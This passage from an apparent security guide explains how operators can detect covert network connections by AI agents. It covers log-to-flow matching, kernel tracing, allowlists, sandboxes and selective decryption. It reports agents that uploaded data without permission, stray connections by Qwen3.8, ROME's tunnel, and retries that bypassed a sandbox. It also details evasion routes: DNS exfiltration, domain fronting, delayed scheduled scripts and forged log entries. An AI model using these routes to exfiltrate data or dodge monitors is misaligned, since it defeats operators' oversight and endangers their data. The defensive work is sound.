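- **Destination:** the call named the host, or a rule for that kind of call permits it.
- **Size:** the flow sends no more data than harmless calls of that kind usually send.

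The operator should also look for logged calls that have no matching flow. The tool may have used a cached copy of a page or reused an open connection. But the sensor may have stopped working, or the log entry may be false.

### A worked episode

Suppose a developer asks an agent to update a program for the latest version of datelib, an invented date library. The harness runs inside the episode's namespace, so the capture includes its calls to the model. The log contains four model calls and three tool calls:

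- 10:00:08 to 10:00:12: open a page on docs.datelib.example in a browser
- 10:00:22 to 10:00:40: install the datelib package
- 10:00:52 to 10:01:10: run the program's tests

The sensors record nine flows.

| Start | Process | Destination | Sent / received (KB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Harness | api.model.example | 610 / 48 | Matches the four model calls |
| 10:00:08 | Browser | docs.datelib.example | 3 / 410 | Matches the page request |
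| 10:00:09 | Browser | fonts.cdn.example | 2 / 90 | Needs a rule for page resources |
| 10:00:09 | Browser | stats.pages.example | 4 / 1 | Needs a rule for page resources |
| 10:00:23 | Installer | index.packages.example | 3 / 60 | Needs a rule for installations |
| 10:00:25 | Installer | files.packages.example | 4 / 2,300 | Needs a rule for installations |
| 10:00:27 | Package script | downloads.codehost.example | 3 / 5,100 | Needs a rule for installations |
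| 10:00:30 | Harness | telemetry.harness.example | 6 / 1 | Needs a rule for telemetry |
| 10:00:33 | Package script | upload.filebox.example | 48 / 2 | Unexplained |

The font and statistics servers are missing from the log because their addresses came from the web page, not the agent. A rule can accept any host the browser contacts while loading a logged page, provided the browser sends that host only a few kilobytes. Without this limit, the rule would also accept an upload by a hostile script on the page.

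The installation command does not specify a server. Two of the hosts belong to the package registry and appear in the installer's settings, so the operator can list them in advance. The third is a code-hosting site, which is harder to list in advance because a script inside the package contacted it to download a compiled component. The operator could install the package in a clean environment and record which hosts it contacts, but someone should review the list before using it, because a malicious version of the package would contact the attacker's server during the clean installation too. Comparing the list with one from the previous version would show which hosts are new.

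The telemetry connection doesn't correspond to any tool call. Turning telemetry off would be simpler, but a rule can accept the connection if it comes from the harness's own process, goes to the host listed in the developer's documentation and stays within the usual size.

Only the 48-kilobyte upload is left. A package script opened it during the installation, so it meets the conditions for time and process. It fails the other two, because neither the log nor the rules account for the destination host, and installing a package should send very little data. Matching by time alone would have treated the upload as part of the installation. If records from the agent's machine also show that the script read a password file just before connecting, the operator has strong evidence of theft without decrypting anything.

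*ShieldNet* (2026) describes a detector that uses a decrypting proxy to classify the traffic of each tool call and filters out package-manager updates as background noise. Any such filter has to be narrow, because one that discarded everything an installer and its scripts did would also discard this upload.

### A matched flow may still be unauthorised

If a hidden instruction in the documentation had led the model itself to run curl and upload the password file, the log would contain the command and the host, so the flow would match. The stray requests from Qwen3.8 would match for the same reason. Matching is therefore best at finding malware and the hidden side effects of tools, and much less useful for finding connections that the model initiated.

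For those, the operator can check where the destination came from by searching the prompt, the configuration and earlier tool results for the host's name. If the name appears nowhere before the call, the model produced it from memory, as Qwen3.8 apparently did. If the name appears only in a web page and the agent then sends data to that host, prompt injection is a likely explanation. Neither result proves that something is wrong, because models know the addresses of many popular sites and agents often have good reason to follow links.

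Harmless but unrequested connections may be common. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) examined 88 task-model combinations in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In eight of them, the agent contacted a service irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent checking a bibliography searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, which its instructions did not mention. An operator who treated every such connection as an attack would get many false alarms.

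A leak through an approved service, such as an access key pushed to the agent's usual repository, can meet all four conditions. The harness's log contains the command or web address in readable form, so the operator can search it for known keys. But if the command uploads a file, the log may contain only the file's name, and a simple search will miss a key that the agent has encoded.

Bühler and colleagues also describe a case disclosed by OpenAI. An agent that had already retrieved the right data uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without permission, because it needed a web address that its browser tool could cite. Somebody would still have to judge whether the task allowed the upload, even though a log of it would be accurate and complete.

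### Trace connections to the commands behind them

A harness logs the command it runs, but often not what the command does. In one of Bühler and colleagues' examples, an attacker adds a line to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The line tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The agent's record contains only one successful command, but the operating system's records show that the script started curl, which opened a private SSH key and connected to an outside server.

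AgentSight, which Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe, collects records of this kind on Linux. It uses eBPF, a feature that lets an administrator run small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs record new processes, opened files and network connections. Others read the agent's messages to and from the model as they pass through the encryption library, before encryption or after decryption. AgentSight then links each model reply to later events in three ways:

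1. It follows the tree of processes that the agent started.
2. It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply.
3. It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the reply in the events themselves.

A second language model checks the combined record for suspicious behavior. In one test, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page where a hidden prompt made it send a collection server a system file that lists user accounts. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This single case, with no false positive rate, shows that the method can work but not how often.

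Reading messages inside the encryption library gives the operator the same private content as decrypting them on the network. An operator who wants to avoid this can collect only the kernel events and take the tool calls from the harness's log.

#### Missed and delayed connections

Some tools check the list of processes at intervals instead of receiving each event, so they can miss short-lived programs. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested this with processes that lived about 16 milliseconds. Checking every 20 milliseconds caught 18 of 30, and checking every 500 milliseconds caught none. The results for network connections were almost the same. A small upload can finish within half a second, so a monitor for covert connections should record events as they happen.

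A missed process can also cause a wrong match. ExecWeave links a logged command to a new process only if exactly one process fits. This reduces the risk of blaming one agent for another's connection, but if the sensor missed the real process and only one similar process fits, ExecWeave links the command to the wrong one.

Following the process tree fails if the agent arranges for a process outside the tree to make the connection. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script and adds it to the system's scheduler. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which connects to an attacker. The scheduler is not part of the agent's process tree, and the delay is far longer than AgentSight's time window.

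AgentLoupe, their alternative, labels each exchange with the model and attaches that label to the processes that follow. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens or runs the file. The connection in the example therefore carries the label of the request that led to the script. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a similar way of marking files and processes. Labels could spread too widely, since many harmless programs may read a file that an agent has edited. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often AgentLoupe's links are wrong.

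#### Detection results and overhead

| Tool | Tested by | Detection | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | One prompt-injection attack, caught | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSpy | Bühler and colleagues | 14 of 18 harmful actions, no false alerts in 32 other runs | No significant difference |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | Two delayed attacks, both traced to their source | 4.5% to 8.0% |
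| ExecWeave | Wong and Chen | Not tested on attacks | 62% to 409% |

Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on their own tasks and measured an overhead of 1.7% to 4.5%, close to the original figures. ExecWeave's much higher figures come from running its portable version on short tests that created many files and processes, so they probably overstate the overhead for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. For AgentSpy, running times varied so much between identical runs that the test could have detected only a large slowdown.

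AgentSpy applies fixed rules, such as raising an alert if a program reads a private key or contacts an unlisted host. In all four actions it missed, a script added an attacker's repository to the project's settings, but the agent never sent anything there. A network monitor would have missed them too, because there was no connection yet. AgentSpy raised no false alerts in 32 runs, which is encouraging, but the true false-alert rate could still be up to about 9%.

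King and colleagues ran a larger test of whether combining the two kinds of record helps. They collected 4,047 agent sessions with 17 kinds of attack, and trained or prompted ten detectors to use the application's records, the operating system's records, or both. They scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. On kinds of attack absent from training, seven of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of record. One of them, XGBoost, scored 0.75 with the operating system's records alone and 0.85 with both.

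Which records worked better depended on the attack. When a tool secretly copied data into a log, detectors scored an average of 0.59 with the application's records and 0.98 with the operating system's. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, they averaged 0.91 and 0.70 respectively, because such attacks mostly changed the agent's text. These detectors classified whole sessions and could use file activity as well as connections, so the scores do not measure how well an operator could match individual flows.

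### When one connection carries many requests

In the worked episode, the harness used one connection for all four model calls. Only the first call coincides with the start of a flow, so the operator has to compare total bytes rather than match calls to flows by start time. Suppose the harness logged requests of 130, 145, 155 and 165 kilobytes, or 595 in all. The flow sent 610 kilobytes, and the remaining 15 could easily be headers and encryption overhead. An extra request with a 2-megabyte file would be obvious, but one with a 40-byte key would be too small to distinguish from that overhead. The totals are comparable only if the harness logs sizes after compression.

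Packet times can reveal a suspicious upload even when the total is plausible. If a large upload begins while the log shows no model call in progress, the operator should investigate.

Browsers can also complicate the comparison, because HTTP/2 lets them use one connection for several sites that share a server and a certificate. The network sensor may then record only the first site's name, and the log will contain page requests that seem to have no matching flow.

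One logged action can also open many connections. In a run that Bühler and colleagues recorded, a few lines of code connected to Crossref, a database of publications, 35 times to look up seven titles. If one logged call could account for any number of connections to the same host, malware could hide its own connections among them, but a limit of one would raise constant false alarms. The operator can set the limit for each tool based on how many connections its calls open in harmless episodes.

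### Keep the records where the agent cannot write

Matching is useful only if the log is accurate. Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Adding a false entry would help an attacker more than deleting a real one, because a deletion leaves a flow with no matching entry. If the package script in the worked episode had written a false entry for a permitted upload to upload.filebox.example, the theft could have passed as a match.

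The harness should therefore send each event as it occurs to a store that the agent's tools cannot reach. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) recommends also keeping the log's signing key out of the tools' reach. The process and network sensors need the same protection.

Signatures and hash chains, in which each entry includes a code computed from the one before, can expose later changes to a log, but they cannot show that the original entries were true or that none were missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log of this type, excludes completeness from its goals. An intruder with enough access could also rewrite the entire chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that an auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with a reference code stored elsewhere.

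Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much an independent record helps. They made a harness omit a model reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 logs still passed the harness's hash-chain check. The team had recorded the model's messages, the processes and the file changes outside the harness, and comparing the two records in both directions revealed every omission and invented sentence.

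In an early test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records despite exemptions chosen beforehand, and further exemptions reduced this to one. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An operator writing rules for page resources and installers should expect to adjust them in a similar way. The comparison used the readable text of the model's messages, so matching encrypted flows will probably be less accurate.

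Logs can be incomplete even without an attack. The coding harness SWE-agent rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and Dai and colleagues found that it records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected calls for this or another reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The rejected calls never ran, so they produced no traffic of their own, but the exchange with the model would appear on the network with no matching log entry.

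Two reliable records may still not show who made a connection. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company's mail gateway records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else uses would rule out the last explanation.

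## Limit destinations and decide when to decrypt

An operator can make covert connections much easier to find by deciding in advance where an agent may connect. A firewall or egress proxy with a default-deny policy refuses every connection except those to an allowlist of approved destinations. Any attempt to connect elsewhere is then enough to raise an alert, even if it is the agent's first contact with that server and lasts less than a second. Detecting it requires no timing history or trained classifier.

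Such a policy would have refused and logged ROME's tunnel and Qwen3.8's calls to Alibaba Cloud, since no task required either destination.

Some refused connections will be harmless. Suppose an operator's agents run 1,000 episodes a day and each contacts 20 destinations. If 1% of those contacts go to harmless sites missing from the list, the policy produces 200 refusals a day, far more than one analyst can investigate. The policy should work much better for agents with narrow jobs, such as the personal assistant that Bouazizi describes, because a person could review the whole list in one sitting. An agent that researches obscure questions would need such a long list that the policy would offer little protection.

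A refused connection can also lead an agent to try other routes, which may be refused too. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes tried an Alibaba proxy after a faked refusal. A real firewall might lead to similar attempts, so the operator should group refusals by episode before counting alerts.

### Outbound policies in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is a service for building and hosting agents. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) introduces Foundry's outbound policies. In September 2026 these were in preview, and Microsoft did not intend them for production use.

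Imam describes an invoice-checking agent that needs only two services, one for payment records and one for vendor details. An invoice might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a new software library might follow an unexpected web address. A check inside the agent's web-request code would miss any call that bypassed that code. Foundry therefore attaches a policy to the hosted agent's definition, outside the code, and allows only two exact hostnames.

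A policy can run in Audit mode, in which the operator observes the agent's calls, or in Enforced mode, which makes denied destinations unreachable. An operator could introduce one as follows:

1. List the hostnames the agent needs, avoiding broad wildcards that a reviewer would struggle to interpret.
2. Run normal tasks in Audit mode and review every destination that is not on the list.
3. Switch to Enforced mode, then test one permitted call and one that the policy should refuse.

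A person should do the review in the second step, since a malicious package could contact its author during the audit.

Foundry separately allows the connections its own platform needs, so a default of "deny" does not block everything the agent's environment sends. A sensor at the network edge would still record this platform traffic, and the operator would need to recognise it.

### The sandbox in Claude Code

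Anthropic documents a sandbox, off by default, for the shell commands that Claude Code runs on a user's machine. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a network namespace with no network connection and can send traffic out only through a proxy outside the sandbox. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including plain SSH, cannot connect, so a tunnel like ROME's would fail unless it went through the proxy.

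Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can approve it for the session or permanently. This makes the list easy to build, but it relies on the user to judge an unfamiliar hostname in the middle of other work. A stricter setting refuses unlisted hosts without asking.

The proxy also refuses an allowed hostname if it resolves only to local addresses, such as the access-key address that Qwen3.8 often produced. This check applies only to hostnames, so the operator should make sure no rule allows the numeric address directly.

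The sandbox has some important gaps:

- Claude Code's web-fetching tool, and any tool servers it starts locally, run outside the sandbox.
- If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may try to run it again without the sandbox. Depending on the settings, this may not require the user's approval.
- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it.

An administrator can turn off the last two behaviours. To cover the other tools as well, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

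### What a server name can verify

Many agent firewalls check the server name without decrypting the connection. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes one that reads the name in the ClientHello, compares it with the list and forwards the encrypted traffic. That name does not necessarily identify the server the client reached. If a firewall checks only the name and lets the client choose the address, malware can connect to its own server under a permitted name. A proxy that receives the name from the client and looks up the address itself prevents this, even with Encrypted Client Hello.

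Even when the client connects to a genuine address, its request may go to a different site. In domain fronting, the client puts a permitted name in the ClientHello and another name in the encrypted request. If both sites share a hosting provider and the provider accepts the mismatch, the request reaches the second site. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, and advises operators concerned about domain fronting to approve narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

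Without decryption, the firewall also cannot check which page the client requests, which account it uses or what it sends.

Some traffic may bypass the name check. E2B, which also provides sandboxes for agents, filters by domain only on ports 80 and 443 and does not support domain filtering for QUIC. An operator who relies on domain names should therefore block QUIC and restrict other ports by IP address.

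DNS lookups need a policy too. A program can leak a stolen access key by looking up a name that starts with the key and ends with a domain the attacker owns. The lookup delivers the key to the attacker's name server, even if the firewall refuses every connection that follows. Each part of a domain name can hold up to 63 characters, enough for a 40-character key. Vercel warns that a policy with approved address ranges but no approved domains leaves lookups unrestricted. Vercel's strictest mode blocks DNS completely, which suits an agent that works on private data and needs no network.

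An operator can also change the policy during an episode. For example, the operator could give a coding agent open network access to download its packages, then close the network before giving it private files. A malicious package could still contact its author during installation, but it would have much less to steal.

### Approved services can carry unapproved data

The main weakness of an allowlist is that an approved service may accept data from anyone. Docker warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com gives an agent access to any content there, including other users' content, and could let it send data out. In the worked episode, an allowlist would have blocked the package script's upload to upload.filebox.example. But if the operator had approved GitHub, the script could have sent the file to an attacker's repository there.

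Model providers present the same problem. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes malware that used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building AI assistants, to communicate with its operator. The malware collected encrypted orders from an OpenAI account, ran them on the victim's machine and posted encrypted results back, all without using a model.

This traffic would have consisted of HTTPS connections to OpenAI's real servers. The destination had a good reputation and a valid certificate, and any allowlist that included OpenAI would have let the connections through. The attackers could also remotely change how long the malware waited before it next checked for commands.

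Microsoft's incident responders found SesameOp in July 2025 through evidence on the machines. They were investigating attackers who had been in an organisation's network for several months, and found that some Visual Studio utilities had loaded malicious libraries. They searched for other utilities with unusual libraries and identified SesameOp by analysing one of the suspicious files they found. OpenAI then disabled an access key and an account that the attackers were believed to have used.

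Microsoft published a query that lists the processes connecting to OpenAI's API, with the number of connections, devices and days for each. On a server that runs only agents, it should usually return just the harness, and a programming utility in the results would deserve immediate investigation. The same utility might look normal on the laptop of a developer who uses several AI tools.

An operator can also block the route that this kind of malware needs. If the harness runs outside the episode's network namespace, the agent's tools usually don't need to contact the model provider, so the operator can leave the provider off the allowlist inside the namespace. This protects against malware that arrives in a package, but not against malware elsewhere on the host.

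The operator can also control which account requests use. Vercel's firewall can add an access key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so programs inside never hold the real key. The SesameOp malware contained the attackers' own key. If the firewall replaced the key in every request to the provider, malware like SesameOp would probably reach the operator's account instead of the attackers', and the exchange of messages would fail. The rule must cover every request to the provider, because the firewall forwards a request unchanged if it matches no rule.

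### Cap the outbound volume

A limit on outbound data can slow a large theft even if the attacker uses an approved destination. The minimum time is simply:

T = S / C, where S is the amount of data and C is the cap.

Under a cap of 1 GB a day, copying 1 TB takes 1,000 days, but a password can be sent at once. For medium-sized files, the delay depends on how the cap works. A 50-megabyte database takes 72 minutes if the cap is a steady rate of about 12 kilobytes a second, but it can leave immediately if the cap is a daily allowance.

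In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary egress bandwidth controls to protect its model weights, a trained model's numerical parameters. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Because the weights are very large, a low limit on outbound bandwidth makes them slow to copy, and unusual bandwidth use can prompt security systems to block the traffic. Anthropic aims to set the limits so low that even an attacker with extensive access to its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It says that introducing the controls also forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems.

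A cap therefore gives other detectors more time, but does not replace them. If defenders take 30 days to find an intruder, a cap of 1 GB a day limits the loss to 30 GB, or 3% of a 1 TB set of weights. The cap has to apply to the whole environment, because ten machines with separate allowances of 1 GB would reduce the time needed to take all the weights from 1,000 days to 100. Compressing the data would also shorten that time.

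Capping traffic is harder for agents that use the internet all day than for a secure environment that holds model weights. Coding episodes in Li and colleagues' dataset averaged about 65 MB, twice the average for all kinds of work, so 1,000 a day would transfer about 65 GB, counting both uploads and downloads. A daily cap of 1 GB on all traffic would stop the work. A cap that covered only uploads to destinations other than the model provider would allow an average of 1 MB per episode, which might be enough for agents that edit code. The connection to the provider would then need a separate check against the sizes in the harness's log.

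### What decryption adds

A developer who runs an agent can often read its requests without breaking the encryption. The harness may already log model calls and tool calls in readable form, but this log does not include what a package script or malware sends.

A proxy that ends TLS can capture more. It works in four steps:

1. The operator creates a certificate authority, which signs certificates, and configures the sandbox to trust it.
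2. When a program connects to a website, the proxy presents its own certificate for that site, signed by this authority.
3. The program accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts and checks it.
4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real website and passes the request on.

Anyone who holds the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that authority. Cloudflare (2026) limits this risk by creating a separate, temporary authority for each sandbox and keeping its private key outside the sandbox, so a stolen key would be useful against only one sandbox.

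Once the proxy decrypts traffic, the operator can write rules about individual requests. On GitHub, for example, a rule could allow uploads only to the company's own repositories. That would stop a package script from sending a password file to a stranger's repository, but an agent could still put the file in one of the company's public repositories, so the proxy would also have to search the contents of uploads.

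Products differ in how closely they tie blocking to decryption. Microsoft's *Control egress*, the documentation for a sandbox service on its Azure cloud, describes three levels of inspection. Only "Full" enforces default-deny rules. It also supports rules about paths and request types, and the proxy logs allowed and denied attempts. "Partial" can alter requests to selected HTTPS hosts but does not support deny rules, and "None" bypasses the proxy. An operator who chose a lower level for privacy would therefore lose the allowlist.

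### Reasons not to decrypt everything

Agents handle private documents, customer records and conversations with employees. Decrypting all their traffic would give the operator's security staff access to this material even when nothing is wrong. The requests also contain access keys and login cookies, so a store of decrypted traffic would be a valuable target for attackers. The proxy should remove keys before it writes anything to the log and keep message contents only when an alert requires them.

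Some programs will not work through the proxy. A program with a pinned certificate accepts only a certificate or key chosen by its developer, so it rejects the proxy's certificate. sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists such programs as unsupported, along with programs that do not trust the added certificate authority. The operator has to replace these programs or exempt them from decryption, and an exempt program needs an especially narrow allowlist.

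Decryption may also reveal less than the operator expects. SesameOp encrypted its messages before sending them over HTTPS, so a decrypting proxy would have captured unreadable text. The proxy could still have recorded an access key that did not belong to the organisation, which would have been a strong warning sign.

An operator often cannot decrypt traffic from agents that somebody else runs. If an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer's proxy can capture only the traffic between the customer and the vendor, so the customer would need the vendor's records to learn which websites the agent contacted. If a developer sells an agent that customers run on their own machines, the customers should decide who may read the traffic. The developer can still provide a sandbox and clear logs. Anthropic, for example, lets an organisation's administrators lock the list of approved domains.

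### Decrypt selectively

In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025), a guide to monitoring TLS 1.3 traffic. NIST's *Now Available* gives intrusion detection and fraud monitoring as reasons to inspect the traffic. It also explains that the guide is for application servers in an organisation's own data centres, so the guide applies to an agent's outbound connections only by analogy.

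The guide covers both "break and inspect", which is what a decrypting proxy does, and passive decryption. In passive decryption, a monitor copies the encrypted packets and decrypts the copies with keys it receives separately. TLS 1.3 creates new keys for each connection, so the server's long-term private key is not enough to decrypt the traffic. An organisation that owns the server can instead use a key with a limited lifetime and share it with the monitor.

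An agent's operator does not own most of the servers the agent contacts, but the client also knows each connection's keys, and many TLS libraries can save them to a file. The operator could store the packets and keys separately, and decrypt only the connections that another test had flagged. Most private traffic would then stay unread. At 33 megabytes per episode, the average across all kinds of work in Li and colleagues' dataset, 1,000 episodes a day would fill about 1 TB in 30 days. Malware with its own TLS library would not save its keys, but if every approved program saves its keys, a connection without saved keys is suspicious.

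An operator with a decrypting proxy can instead choose which destinations to inspect. Vercel's firewall, for example, decrypts only connections to domains with rules that require it. It makes sense to inspect approved services that accept uploads from many users, particularly when the agent can read sensitive files. Calls to the model provider are a lower priority if the harness already logs them reliably.

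The table suggests a starting point for several common situations.

| Situation | Start with | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a narrow job and a few known services | Allowlist | Any other destination is an alert |
| Coding agent on the operator's servers | Allowlist and records | Package scripts may contact hosts that the agent's commands do not name |
| Research agent that visits many unfamiliar sites | Records | A short allowlist would block its work, but the log can explain most visits |
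| Agent with sensitive files and access to a service such as GitHub | Decryption for that service, plus an allowlist | The server name does not identify the account or repository |
| Possible malware on an agent's host | Metadata and process records | Malware may connect between episodes or from an unexpected program |
| Model weights or another very large secret | Allowlist and a volume cap based on metadata | The cap delays the theft, giving defenders time to detect it |
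| Employees' agents on laptops, where decryption would intrude too much | Metadata only | Destinations and processes can reveal unapproved agents without exposing messages |
| Agent on a vendor's servers | The vendor's records | The customer's sensors cannot observe the agent's own connections |
| Agent that customers run themselves | Allowlist and records under the customer's control | The developer may have no right to collect the traffic |
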